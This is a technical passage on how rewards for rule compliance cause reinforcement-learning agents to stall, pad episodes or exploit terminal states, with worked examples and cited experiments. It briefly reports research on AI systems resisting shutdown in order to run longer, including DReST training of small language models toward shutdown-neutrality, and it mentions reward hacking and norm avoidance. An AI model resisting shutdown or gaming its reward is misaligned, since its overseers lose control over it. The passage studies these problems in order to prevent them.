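The theorem covers how policies compare, but not which one an agent will have learned by the time training stops. Klassen notes that it extends to near-optimal policies, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. A policy that is 5 points short of the best is still 5 points short after shaping. For the same reason, no potential can widen the narrow margin of about 5 points that the delivery robot's original reward gives a prompt lawful delivery over circling at γ = 0.99.

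What shaping changes is the starting point for learning. Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated returns, called Q-values, for each action in each state. After each step, the program moves one entry towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(state) added to every entry. For the shaped learner, the error that drives each update is

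r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current) + γ × (best next Q) − (current Q).

The other learner has the potentials in its Q-values instead of its reward, and its error is the same. If both learners have the same experiences, they therefore make the same updates throughout training. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state, as it does in the most common methods.

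A potential works like an initial guess that experience can correct. In the refunded violation, the agent starts out treating the situation after a violation as 100 points worse than it otherwise would, then learns that the later refunds cancel this loss. A half-trained agent may therefore follow a rule that it would break after more training, and a designer who stopped the test early could wrongly conclude that the potential had enforced the rule.

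The best potential is the true value of each state under the optimal policy. The shaped reward then averages zero for an optimal action and less than zero for any other, so the agent hardly has to look ahead. Designers rarely know these values, but they can approximate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, on a grid where a move succeeded 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

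Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the learner's initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko used the true values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Learners whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. Those that started at 0 improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 fixed this. A bad potential can also slow learning, although Parr observes that the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change.

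### Leaving out the discount

Discounting can make shaping rewards negative even when an agent makes progress. At γ = 0.99, a robot that moves from a potential of 100 to 101 receives −0.01. Müller and Kudenko show that an improvement from a positive potential Φ must exceed (1 − γ)Φ/γ, about 1.01 here, to earn a positive reward. A robot that approaches its goal in very small steps may lose points with each one and recover none of them until later in the calculation.

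Jeon, Heim and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that the discount made learning unstable when they trained a simulated humanoid to run. They compared ordinary bonuses for upright posture, body height and well-placed joints with potential-based versions of the same bonuses. The potential-based versions sped up learning only slightly, much less than other researchers had reported on simpler problems. Their main advantage was that they were easier to tune, because changing their size affected training much less.

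To get stable training, the researchers replaced γ with 1 in the shaping reward while the agent went on discounting its return at 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. The replacement adds

(1 − γ)Φ(next state)

to the correct shaping reward on every step. At γ = 0.99, the robot thus receives 1% of the ordinary bonus that the potential was meant to replace. Parr also notes that people sometimes skip the discount.

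For a robot that only has to keep running, this small bonus probably does little harm. In a task with an end, it can make the agent stall again. An agent waiting beside a door, at a potential of 150, should lose 1.5 points per step. Without the discount in F, it loses nothing by waiting, whereas if it goes through the door it gains 100 points and loses 150, so it stays where it is, as in the undiscounted example.

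### Changing potentials and arbitrary advice

The potential can change during training, as long as the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering. The shaping reward becomes γ times the new potential of the next state, minus the potential the current state had when the agent entered it, and the intermediate terms still cancel in the discounted sum. A designer could therefore adjust the potential as deadlines approach or estimates improve.

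The potential can also depend on the action, but then the agent has to add Φ(state, action) back to its estimate before it chooses. Suppose a norm against cutting wood gives that action a potential of −100, and γ is 0.9. The merchant loses 90 points on the step before it cuts and gains 100 on the step when it does. At the tree, it has already taken the loss, so without the correction, cutting looks more attractive than it would with no shaping. With the correction, the norm has no effect on the optimal policy.

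Some researchers have tried to convert any bonus into a potential automatically. One such bonus would be a compliance reward of 1 for every lawful step. Dynamic potential-based advice treats the bonus as expert advice and learns a potential from it while the agent learns the task. Its inventors believed that the optimal policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed an error in their proof. The sum of the shaping rewards leaves the action's current potential, which changes as the method learns, rather than its initial value of zero.

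The researchers demonstrated the flaw on a grid of four squares, with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. It found the route once they added the missing correction. But with the correction, the agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal. The learned potentials kept becoming more negative, so the correction subtracted more than the agent had gained and discouraged the moves the expert recommended.

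Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping. It leaves the reward unchanged and separately estimates the value of following the advice. When the agent chooses an action, it adds this estimate to the value it has learned from the task, with a weight that falls to zero over a set number of episodes. Agents using the method found the best route on the small grid even with bad advice, and good advice helped them learn faster on a larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

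If the advice were a compliance reward, an agent could practise lawful behaviour early in training. Once the weight on that reward reached zero, it would no longer give the agent a reason to stall, but the agent would also have no reason to obey unless the task's own reward gave it one.

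## Changing when and how compliance is paid for

A designer can keep a reward for compliance but change which events earn it or when it arrives. Most such changes stop idle steps from earning points but create other unintended incentives. The corridor illustrates these incentives, again with R = 100 and, unless stated otherwise, γ = 0.99. Some examples include the forbidden strip at step 3.

### One bonus for a clean run

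The simplest change is to give the agent a single bonus B at completion if it has broken no norm. A run that ends at step n without a violation then has a return of γⁿ(R + B), which shrinks with every step of delay. With B = 50, the return is 135.7 if the agent finishes at step 10 and 54.9 if it finishes at step 100, so the agent goes straight to the door.

This also works for the merchant, who had no reason to obey the wood ban however large the per-step reward was. At γ = 0.9, a bonus above 194.1 makes obeying the best policy. An immediate penalty only had to exceed 103.14, but the bonus must be larger because it arrives six steps after the tree and is discounted at each step. The bonus has no upper limit, because a merchant who stays with the bandits never collects it.

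The weakness is that the agent has no incentive to comply after its first violation, because it has already lost the bonus. In the corridor with the strip, every run that reaches the door breaks the norm at step 3, so no such run can earn the bonus. If a second violation at step 5 saves three steps, the agent commits it, since it loses no reward by doing so. Likewise, a delivery robot that runs one red light by accident has no reason to stop at the next. A separate bonus for each norm would still give the robot a reason to follow the others, but not the one it has already broken.

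*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* tests a reward of this kind. A simulated robot in a shop has to pick up a pack of batteries and then pay at the cash register. It receives 1 point when it has fulfilled every norm, which ends the episode, and loses 0.0001 points per step for up to 2,000 steps. This reward does not favour delay, but the robot gets no feedback on any single norm until it has fulfilled them all.

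The researchers therefore also considered a reward for each norm as the robot fulfils it. They warn that a robot can then break one rule about timing, collect the rewards for all the others and settle into that behaviour. One remedy they describe is to cancel all later rewards after a violation. But if the robot can't undo the violation, it can spend the rest of the episode, perhaps more than a thousand steps, in a state where no norm affects its reward.

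### Penalties settled at the end

To keep the norm in force after a first violation, the designer could count violations and subtract a penalty for each one at completion. With a penalty of 40, finishing gives the agent 100 points after a clean run, 60 after one violation, 20 after two and −20 after three. Never finishing gives it 0, so after a third violation the agent stays in the corridor.

The deterrent has also weakened by then. The first two violations each reduce the value of finishing by 40 points, but with the third, the agent loses only the 20 points it could still have earned. It loses nothing with the fourth, because it no longer intends to finish and take the penalty. If breaking the rule brings some other gain, such as wood, the agent can keep breaking it indefinitely.

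Applying the penalties at the time limit as well as at the door doesn't fully solve this. An agent with three violations would lose 120 points at the time limit, compared with 20 at the door. But discounting shrinks the later loss, and at γ = 0.99 waiting still gives the agent a higher return if more than 178 steps remain. Subtracting each penalty when the violation occurs avoids the problem.

A designer who has to apply all rewards and penalties at the end of an episode could instead multiply the completion reward by 0.6 for each violation. Finishing is then worth 100, 60, 36 or 21.6 points after zero, one, two or three violations, so it is always better than waiting. Each further violation still lowers the reward, though by less than the one before.

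### Payment when a norm applies

The original restraining bolt rewarded the agent for following rules even when they required nothing of it. Rewarding the agent only when the trigger occurs and it complies removes this flaw. The delivery robot gets points for stopping when a pedestrian is waiting, but none on an empty street. Pacing in an ordinary stretch of corridor also earns nothing, because no trigger occurs there.

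The agent now gains by finding triggers. Suppose there is a crossing beside the door, and a four-step loop through it earns the agent t points on the first step. Another lap is worthwhile if t is above (1 − γ⁴)R, or 3.94. The delivery robot could do the same by circling a block with a busy crossing.

The merchant's trigger is being at a tree, so it can keep earning the reward for not cutting without moving. At γ = 0.9, that reward must exceed 103.14 to protect the wood. From the tree, the rest of the trip is worth 53.1 points, and delaying it by one step loses 5.3. A reward large enough to prevent cutting is therefore far more than enough to keep the merchant beside the tree.

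Giving the reward only once per tree stops this, but the merchant still gains from visiting more trees. With a reward of 104, it would walk eight steps out of its way, and eight back, to leave a second tree standing. The designer can limit such detours by capping the number of rewards in an episode, but the merchant then gets no reward for following the norm after it reaches the cap.

Penalties create the opposite incentive, to prevent triggers or bring about an exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer intended. Its test cases distinguish norms that the agent itself can make inapplicable from norms that something else overrides. For instance, a delivery robot that may enter the bus lane to let an ambulance through could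 gain by driving where ambulances are common.

### Payment by the share of lawful steps

A designer might try to remove the advantage of a long episode by rewarding the proportion of compliant steps, since a fully compliant run then scores 100% regardless of its length.

But episode length matters again once the agent has broken a rule. One violation in 10 steps gives a score of 90%, and one in 100 steps gives 99%. Suppose the agent receives 100 points times this score at completion, on top of R. Without discounting, an agent with one violation gains by pacing until the last moment. At γ = 0.999, it does best to finish at step 23, where it earns 191.2 points compared with 188.1 at step 10. At γ = 0.99, padding is worthwhile with three violations but not with one.

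Longer runs also reduce the penalty for each violation. On a trip of 100 steps, each violation lowers the bonus by only one point, so an agent that follows a norm on short training routes may have almost no incentive to follow it on longer ones. A designer who tested only runs without violations would find no incentive to stall.

The designer could instead score the agent by the share of triggered duties it fulfilled, such as the share of red lights at which the robot stopped. Parking would no longer improve the score, but the robot could raise it by driving to extra red lights and stopping at them.

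### Limits on expected violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on violations and the training algorithm finds the penalty. *CSPO* (2026) gives the standard definition. Each constraint has a cost function, which here would be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A policy is acceptable if the expected discounted total of each cost is within the limit, and the agent looks for the acceptable policy with the highest return.

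Algorithms often handle the limit with a multiplier, λ. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method. With J for the expected return, J_C for the expected cost and d for the limit, the agent maximises

J − λ(J_C − d),

while a second update changes λ. The multiplier tends to rise while the expected cost is above the limit and fall while it is below, but never drops under zero. At any given moment, λd is a constant that the agent can't affect, so the agent faces an ordinary penalty of λ points per violation. The difference from a fixed penalty is that λ adjusts itself during training.

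In the corridor, one crossing of the strip at step 3 counts as 0.97 violations after discounting. If the agent also takes the forbidden shortcut at step 5, the total is 1.92. Suppose the limit is 1, λ starts at 0, and each update raises λ by the amount by which the total exceeds the limit. At first the agent takes the shortcut, so λ rises by 0.92 per update. After four updates it reaches 3.7, which is above the 2.9 needed to deter the agent from the shortcut. The agent then crosses the strip once and follows the rule afterwards.

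The agent's cost is now slightly below the limit, so λ falls by 0.03 per update until the agent gains by taking the shortcut again. In the long run, the agent takes the shortcut in about 3% of its runs, which brings its average cost to exactly 1, because it gains by using the full limit. Since the limit applies to an average, it doesn't guarantee that any single run stays below 1.

#### A limit of zero

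If the limit is set at zero, λ can rise but never fall, because the number of violations can't be negative. In the corridor with the strip, λ passes 93.2 after 95 updates, and from then on the agent does better by never setting off. It then commits no violations, so λ stops changing and the agent stays where it is. An oversized fixed penalty causes the same freezing, but here the designer didn't choose the penalty.

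If crossing the strip broke the rule only 1% of the time, λ would have to exceed about 9,320 before the agent froze. λ would rise by only about 0.01 per update, so reaching that value would take almost a million updates. Training could end first, and the designer would see an agent that reached the door reliably, even though more training would eventually make it freeze.

A limit above zero can still be too low for the task. With d = 0.5, the agent can meet the limit by setting off in 52% of its runs and staying put in the rest. If it has a clock, it can also stall until step 69 and then cross every time, because a crossing that late counts as only 0.5 after discounting. Both policies return 46.6 points.

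#### Per task, not per step

*e-COP* (2024) uses undiscounted totals over fixed-length episodes, so a crossing counts the same whenever it happens, and waiting no longer helps the agent meet the limit. The best action may then depend on how much time remains, so the method learns a separate policy for each time step.

Some methods limit the average cost per step instead. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines this kind of limit alongside one on the discounted total. An average makes sense for a machine that runs continuously, but it brings back the problem with compliance shares. If a delivery robot can't avoid one violation per five-minute trip, and the limit allows one every ten minutes, the robot can comply by parking for five minutes after each delivery. A limit of one violation per delivery gives it no reason to park.

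A limit that spans many episodes similarly lets good episodes offset bad ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires acceptable performance in every episode. It gives the example of a robot that must not suffer any damage while it learns to walk. A constraint spanning many episodes can't ensure this.

The designer therefore needs to know how many violations are unavoidable in a competent run, and set the limit for one task at or a little above that number. If that number is unknown, a trial with a moderate fixed penalty can provide an estimate.

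### Blocking forbidden actions

Shielding uses a filter to remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The agent gets no reward for compliance and no penalty for violations, so neither stalling nor padding raises its return.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, analyses such a filter, the normative supervisor. The supervisor uses a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, to work out which actions comply with the norms in the current situation, and removes the others from the trained agent's options. This can handle exceptions and conflicts between norms that would be hard to express as rewards. Running a theorem prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld also shows how to replace it with a function constructed in advance, which greatly shortens training.

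Because the supervisor works separately from the agent, the agent can't take the norms into account when it plans. It can't learn to avoid situations where compliance is impossible, and its behaviour is no longer optimal. Suppose a delivery robot turns into a street where the only way forward is a bus lane and U-turns are forbidden. The supervisor permits the turn, because the turn itself breaks no rule, and then blocks both ways out. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to check several moves ahead.

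In the corridor with the strip, the filter keeps the agent away from the door. An agent trained without the filter may keep choosing whichever permitted action it rates highest, and so pace up and down. This looks like stalling, but the agent gets no reward for it, so reducing a compliance reward wouldn't help.

For situations without a compliant action, Neufeld proposes counting the violations that each action would cause and using the counts in training. The agent can then learn which of two bad actions is less bad, and weigh a violation now against one later. This helps a robot that breaks some norm whatever it does, but it doesn't help in the corridor, because standing still causes no violations. If compliance ranks above the task, the agent still waits, like the merchant who circled near home. The designer has to add a norm against waiting or permit the crossing.

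### Rewards that are neutral about length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley and his collaborators have developed a reward that removes an agent's preference for long or short runs. They worry that an AI system might resist shutdown because it could achieve more by running longer. An agent that delays finishing its task to collect compliance rewards also prefers longer runs.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Thornley proves that these preferences, together with some other conditions, lead an agent to maximise its expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. The agent would therefore give up nothing to make a longer run more likely.

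The training method is called discounted reward for same-length trajectories, or DReST. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried it on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and a button lets it extend a run. In run i, a coin of value v earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the multiplier above, k is the number of available lengths, and n counts how often the agent has already chosen the current length. The last term, m, is the highest total the agent could collect in a run of that length.

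Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, since a perfect short run and a perfect long run both score 1 before the power of λ is applied. That power then discourages the agent from repeating the same length. With λ = 0.8, an agent that has chosen the long run five times and the short run once would earn 41% as much for another perfect long run as for a perfect short one. The agent can't tell from its surroundings which lengths it has chosen before, so it does well by choosing at random.

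#### Recent experiments

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested them on grids that weren't used in training. Usefulness was the share of available coins that an agent collected, given the episode length it chose. Neutrality was how evenly the agent chose between two lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 if it chose each equally often.

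| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A2C, like PPO, is an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of roughly 79 to 21, so these agents still favoured one length. The researchers hadn't expected the gain in usefulness, and suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

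A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models chose between written descriptions of short and long runs with different scores. After training, both picked the long run about half the time and almost always took the better option of each length.

A harder test gave the models an option that made a longer run more likely. Choosing it raised their expected score overall but lowered their score at any given length. This resembles stalling, where an agent gives something up to keep collecting reward. Training roughly halved the average probability of choosing this option. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The models had seen no such gambles in training, so this result is more informative than the even split. However, Llama also became less likely to extend a run when doing so would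 have improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid the option itself.

These are small models answering multiple-choice questions. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *ShutdownMod*, interrupting seven models with stop requests during programming tasks, but they don't report that any of the models had DReST training.

#### What neutrality costs

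In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, enough to reach a second coin. A neutral agent presses the button half the time. It would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins, so the loss has no upper limit.

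Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense because they would act like agents that are certain they can't affect how long they run. The researchers plan to test this claim. They also accept that neutrality alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown.

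For a designer worried about stalling, the drawback of DReST is that it gives the agent no reason to finish early. In the undiscounted corridor with a compliance reward of 0.5 per step, finishing at step 10 earned 105 points and finishing at step 200 earned 200. After division by m, both score 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it can finish at any step from 10 to 200 and chooses among them with equal probability, it takes 105 steps on average. A delivery is therefore a poor fit for DReST, which suits tasks where the agent shouldn't care when it stops.

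Dividing by m could still be useful without the power of λ. Combined with a small penalty per step, it would make the clean ten-step run the best one. The designer would need at least a rough value of m for every length, which can take a lot of computation in a large environment.

### The designs compared

These approaches differ in whether they reward idling, whether they reward finishing quickly, whether the norm changes what the best policy does, and whether it still does so after a first violation. An agent gains by finishing quickly whenever a discounted reward comes at the end. *ProCredit* (2026), on training agents that work over multiple turns, calls this a length tax, because a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward. In its experiments, discounting shortened runs at all three levels of task difficulty. Discounting discourages stalling but also makes a forbidden shortcut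 more valuable, so the compliance reward or penalty has to outweigh the benefit of the time saved.

The table applies when the completion reward is positive and γ is below 1. "If large enough" means the reward or penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the violation.

| Design | Does idling pay? | Does haste pay? | Does the norm bind at the optimum? | Does it bind after a first violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
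| Points per lawful step | Yes, above (1 − γ)R | Only below that threshold | If large enough, but the agent may stall | Yes, if the automaton resets |
| Immediate penalty per violation | Only if finishing costs more in penalties than it earns | Yes, otherwise | If large enough | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping alone | Only if it already did | Only if it already did | No, unless the task's reward includes it | No, unless the task's reward includes it |
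| Bonus for a clean run | No | Yes | If large enough and a clean run is possible | No |
| Penalties settled at completion | Once they exceed R | Until they exceed R | If large enough | Until finishing is worth nothing |
| Payment per kept trigger | If the agent can repeat triggers | If it can't | If large enough | Yes |
| Share of lawful steps | After violations, if discounting is weak | After a clean run | Weakly on long runs | Yes, but padding weakens it |
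| Limit on violations per task | If the limit is too low for the task | Yes, otherwise | Yes, on average | Yes, through the multiplier |
| Blocking forbidden actions | No, but the agent may get trapped | Yes | Yes, by force | Yes |
| Length-neutral reward | No | No | Only if the reward within each length includes it | Only if the reward within each length includes it |

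## Terminal states and time limits in training code

In nearly all the designs compared above, the incentive to finish depends on the reward the agent receives after finishing. Standard training code sets that reward to zero, and the reward's designer may never have read the line that does this.

Like Q-learning, most algorithms correct an estimate after every step by moving it towards a target. For a state's value, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on, the target is:

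target = reward + γ × (1 − ended) × value of the next state

"Ended" is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 otherwise. On the last step the second term disappears, so a terminal state has a value of zero. The formula uses one estimate to correct another, which engineers call bootstrapping.

A terminal state's value of zero is the lowest any state can have if every step gives a positive reward, and the highest if every step gives a negative one. A designer who notices this can correct it by adding a constant to the rewards or assigning a potential to the terminal state. The problem is easy to miss when a program sets the rewards, as in adversarial imitation learning, where researchers have studied it most closely.

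### Rewards for resembling an expert

The second network that sets the rewards in adversarial imitation learning is called the discriminator. It takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert. The reward at each step rises with D, and researchers commonly use three formulas:

| D | Always positive: −ln(1 − D) | Always negative: ln D | Either sign: ln D − ln(1 − D) |
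|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rank single steps in the same order. They differ in how a step compares with the zero at the end.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight through. An imitator goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The expert never steps back, so under the always-positive formula the backward step earns 0. The detour earns the reward for the first step twice and delays the reward for the last step by two steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the detour gives a higher total discounted reward than the direct path unless the first step earns less than about 2% as much as the last. With a fully trained discriminator, the first step earns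 63% as much as the last, so the direct path gives more only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, by Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, gives a similar calculation for an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish for 1 point or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. The loop has a higher discounted return than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, and at 0.99 its return is about 50 points. This is the corridor problem with a completion reward no larger than the reward for an ordinary step.

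In experiments, the always-positive formula helped or hurt depending on whether the task rewarded a long episode. Kostrikov and colleagues tried it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They used an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for everything, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 on every step. It reached a score of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, and outperformed a policy that copied the expert's actions directly. The robot learned to stay up without learning anything from the expert, because falling ended the rewards.

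The same formula failed completely on a robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The arm had 600 human demonstrations to learn from, but success would have ended its rewards. The always-negative formula has the opposite weakness because it penalises every step. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with it collapse in environments where they should survive.

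### Giving the end its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by letting the discriminator score the end as well. Whenever a run reaches a terminal state, their program adds a step into an absorbing state and a step from that state to itself. It does this for the expert's runs and the agent's. An extra input marks the absorbing state, and the discriminator scores it like any other state. The final step is then worth

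r(last step) + γ × r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ).

If the absorbing state earns 0.69 per step, counting its future rewards adds about 69 points at γ = 0.99. This is roughly what the agent would get by continuing to earn reward at that rate, so it no longer loses reward by finishing. In the paper's experiments, putting the formula directly into the code made training much less stable than learning the value through ordinary updates. With the learned reward, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

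*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) supports the diagnosis with a much larger study of more than 500,000 agents, trained with different combinations of settings. In five of the ten tasks, a longer episode usually meant better behaviour. On these tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the others when there was no absorbing state. Adding one removed this advantage, which suggests that the advantage came largely from the sign of the reward and had little to do with imitation.

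The method has trouble when episodes can end in several ways, because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. Jena and colleagues tested it on five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it has skipped the red one, and DistShift ends at the goal or in lava. The success rates were:

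| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In GoToDoor, the agent with a learned end reward succeeded about as often as one that opened a door at random. If most of the return comes from being in the absorbing state, the agent gains little by choosing the correct door. The comparison used only three training runs per method, and the researchers used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm. But a designer who gives every ending the same compensation should expect the same difficulty.

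### When the neutral reward isn't neutral

Jena and colleagues call the third formula neutral because it can be positive or negative. Any loop includes at least one step the expert wouldn't take, and with an ideal discriminator the penalty for that step is as large as the reward for an expert step. An agent therefore gains nothing by looping.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) reports a different result on other tasks. It compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with scores normalised so that good imitation is near 1. The neutral reward scored 1.1 on HalfCheetah and 0.91 on Reacher, both of which run for a fixed number of steps. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, it scored between −0.004 and 0.014, while the always-positive formula scored above 1.

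Kostrikov and colleagues had already described the likely cause. Early in training, a discriminator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so D is low and the neutral reward is negative at almost every step. The agent then gains by ending the episode, and learns to do that before it learns to imitate the expert. Orsini and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they combined the neutral reward with an absorbing state, it did best in every environment with machine-generated demonstrations.

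The problem also appears in driving simulation. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) reports that a more accurate discriminator leaves simulated drivers with less incentive to avoid crashing or driving off the road, since both end the episode. Its method adds an offset to the reward and adjusts the offset during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. This suits a car that should keep driving, but in a task the agent should complete, a positive average would work like a compliance reward and could keep the agent from finishing.

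*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes shifting the learned reward for robot arms in the other direction, by subtracting an upper bound on it. The reward at every step is then negative, so the arm gains by completing its task. As with any always-negative reward, this is safe only if the arm has no quicker way to end the episode, such as dropping the object.

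Failures that end an episode can also distort learning even when there is no per-step reward. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals from records of which states tend to follow which. A failure cuts off the states the agent would have reached later, but the standard method considers only the relative frequency of the states it did reach, so it overestimates the agent's prospects. Correcting for this improved both survival and success in navigation and locomotion tasks. The correction applies only to failures. It counts runs that reach the time limit as survived, and the paper leaves a better treatment of them to future work.

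All of this makes imitation-learning results hard to interpret when episodes vary in length. According to the documentation of imitation, a library of imitation-learning programs, agents can solve some popular test tasks by learning only the sign of the reward. The library's adversarial methods stop with an error if episodes vary in length, unless the user switches off the check. An absorbing state doesn't solve the problem, according to the documentation, because it only lets every algorithm exploit the information in the endings equally well.

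Dsouza (2022) demonstrated the leak in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* by training a discriminator without any expert data. The discriminator gave every observation the same negative reward. Agents with this reward learned several maze tasks from images, while agents that had the expert data failed. The constant-reward agents didn't learn a maze with lava, where the quickest way to end the episode was the wrong one.

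### When time runs out

When a time limit truncates a run, the code should bootstrap from the next state's estimated value instead of treating future rewards as zero. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* traces a common error to older versions of its interface, which had a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation. Code that multiplies the next state's value by (1 − done) drops future rewards at every timeout. The correct version multiplies by (1 − terminated).

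Suppose the corridor agent starts beside the door, with R = 100, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps. If the code bootstraps at the limit, the agent learns that pacing is worth 100c, as if there were no limit. It stalls when c is above 1, the usual threshold.

If the code treats the timeout as a terminal state and the agent can't observe the time, the value updates conflict. The agent sees the same surroundings on every step, but more reward follows 199 steps out of 200 and none follows the last. The estimated value of pacing settles at about 67c, a third lower than it would be without this mistake, and the threshold at which the agent never leaves rises to about 1.5.

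Relying on this as a remedy would be unwise. Pardo and colleagues point out that the apparent chance of a timeout depends on the agent's current behaviour. At c = 1.2, an agent that always leaves at once never reaches the time limit, so waiting one more step looks worth 1.2 + 99 = 100.2 points. That is slightly more than leaving, so the agent starts to pace. Once it reaches the limit, the estimate falls to 99.7 and the agent goes back to leaving. An engineer might see either behaviour, depending on when training stopped.

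With a clock, the agent can learn the correct value for each remaining number of steps. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Timeout in the code | Clock | c = 0.5 | c = 1.2 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Visible | Leaves at once | Leaves at the last moment | Leaves at the last moment |
| Termination | Hidden | Leaves at once | Switches back and forth | Never leaves |
| Truncation | Hidden | Leaves at once | Never leaves | Never leaves |

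Bootstrapping at the time limit is a poor choice when the agent can observe the time remaining. The target at the limit then uses the estimated value of a state with no time left, but the agent never acts from such a state, so training never corrects the estimate.

With a penalty per step instead of a reward, the error has the opposite effect. At −1 per step, wandering forever is worth −100, but if the code treats timeouts as terminal states, the estimate settles at about −67. Wandering looks less bad than it is, so the agent has less reason to finish.

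Pardo and colleagues tested these choices in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. The agent lost 1 point for each move and nothing for standing still, and each episode lasted three steps. An agent that could see the time remaining went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that couldn't see the time set off for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there. An agent trained with bootstrapping at timeouts headed for the more valuable goal from everywhere, which would be right if the time limit were there only to make training easier.

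The same differences appeared in Hopper. Robots with a clock learned to throw themselves forward just before time ran out, to gain a little distance. Without a clock or discounting, training became very unstable, and the robot could end up stalling by hopping on the spot to collect the bonus for staying upright, even though the task had no finish to delay. With bootstrapping, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

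Timeouts also affect algorithms that store old steps and learn from them repeatedly. The frequency of timeouts changes as the agent's behaviour changes, and the stored timeouts become misleading. In another grid, where the agent lost 1 point per step, performance fell quickly as the researchers enlarged the store. When they bootstrapped at timeouts, the size of the store made almost no difference.

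The designer also chooses whether finishing the task ends the episode. If the delivery robot drives on to another parcel after each handover, the episode can continue too. The robot then earns its point per second before and after every delivery, so a delivery adds 200 points without reducing the per-second reward, and the robot no longer gains by circling at any discount factor. But the simulator has to supply the next parcel. If the engineer only relabels the handover as a truncation, the target includes the value of a state from which the robot never acts, and that value could be anything.

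### Caution in offline learning

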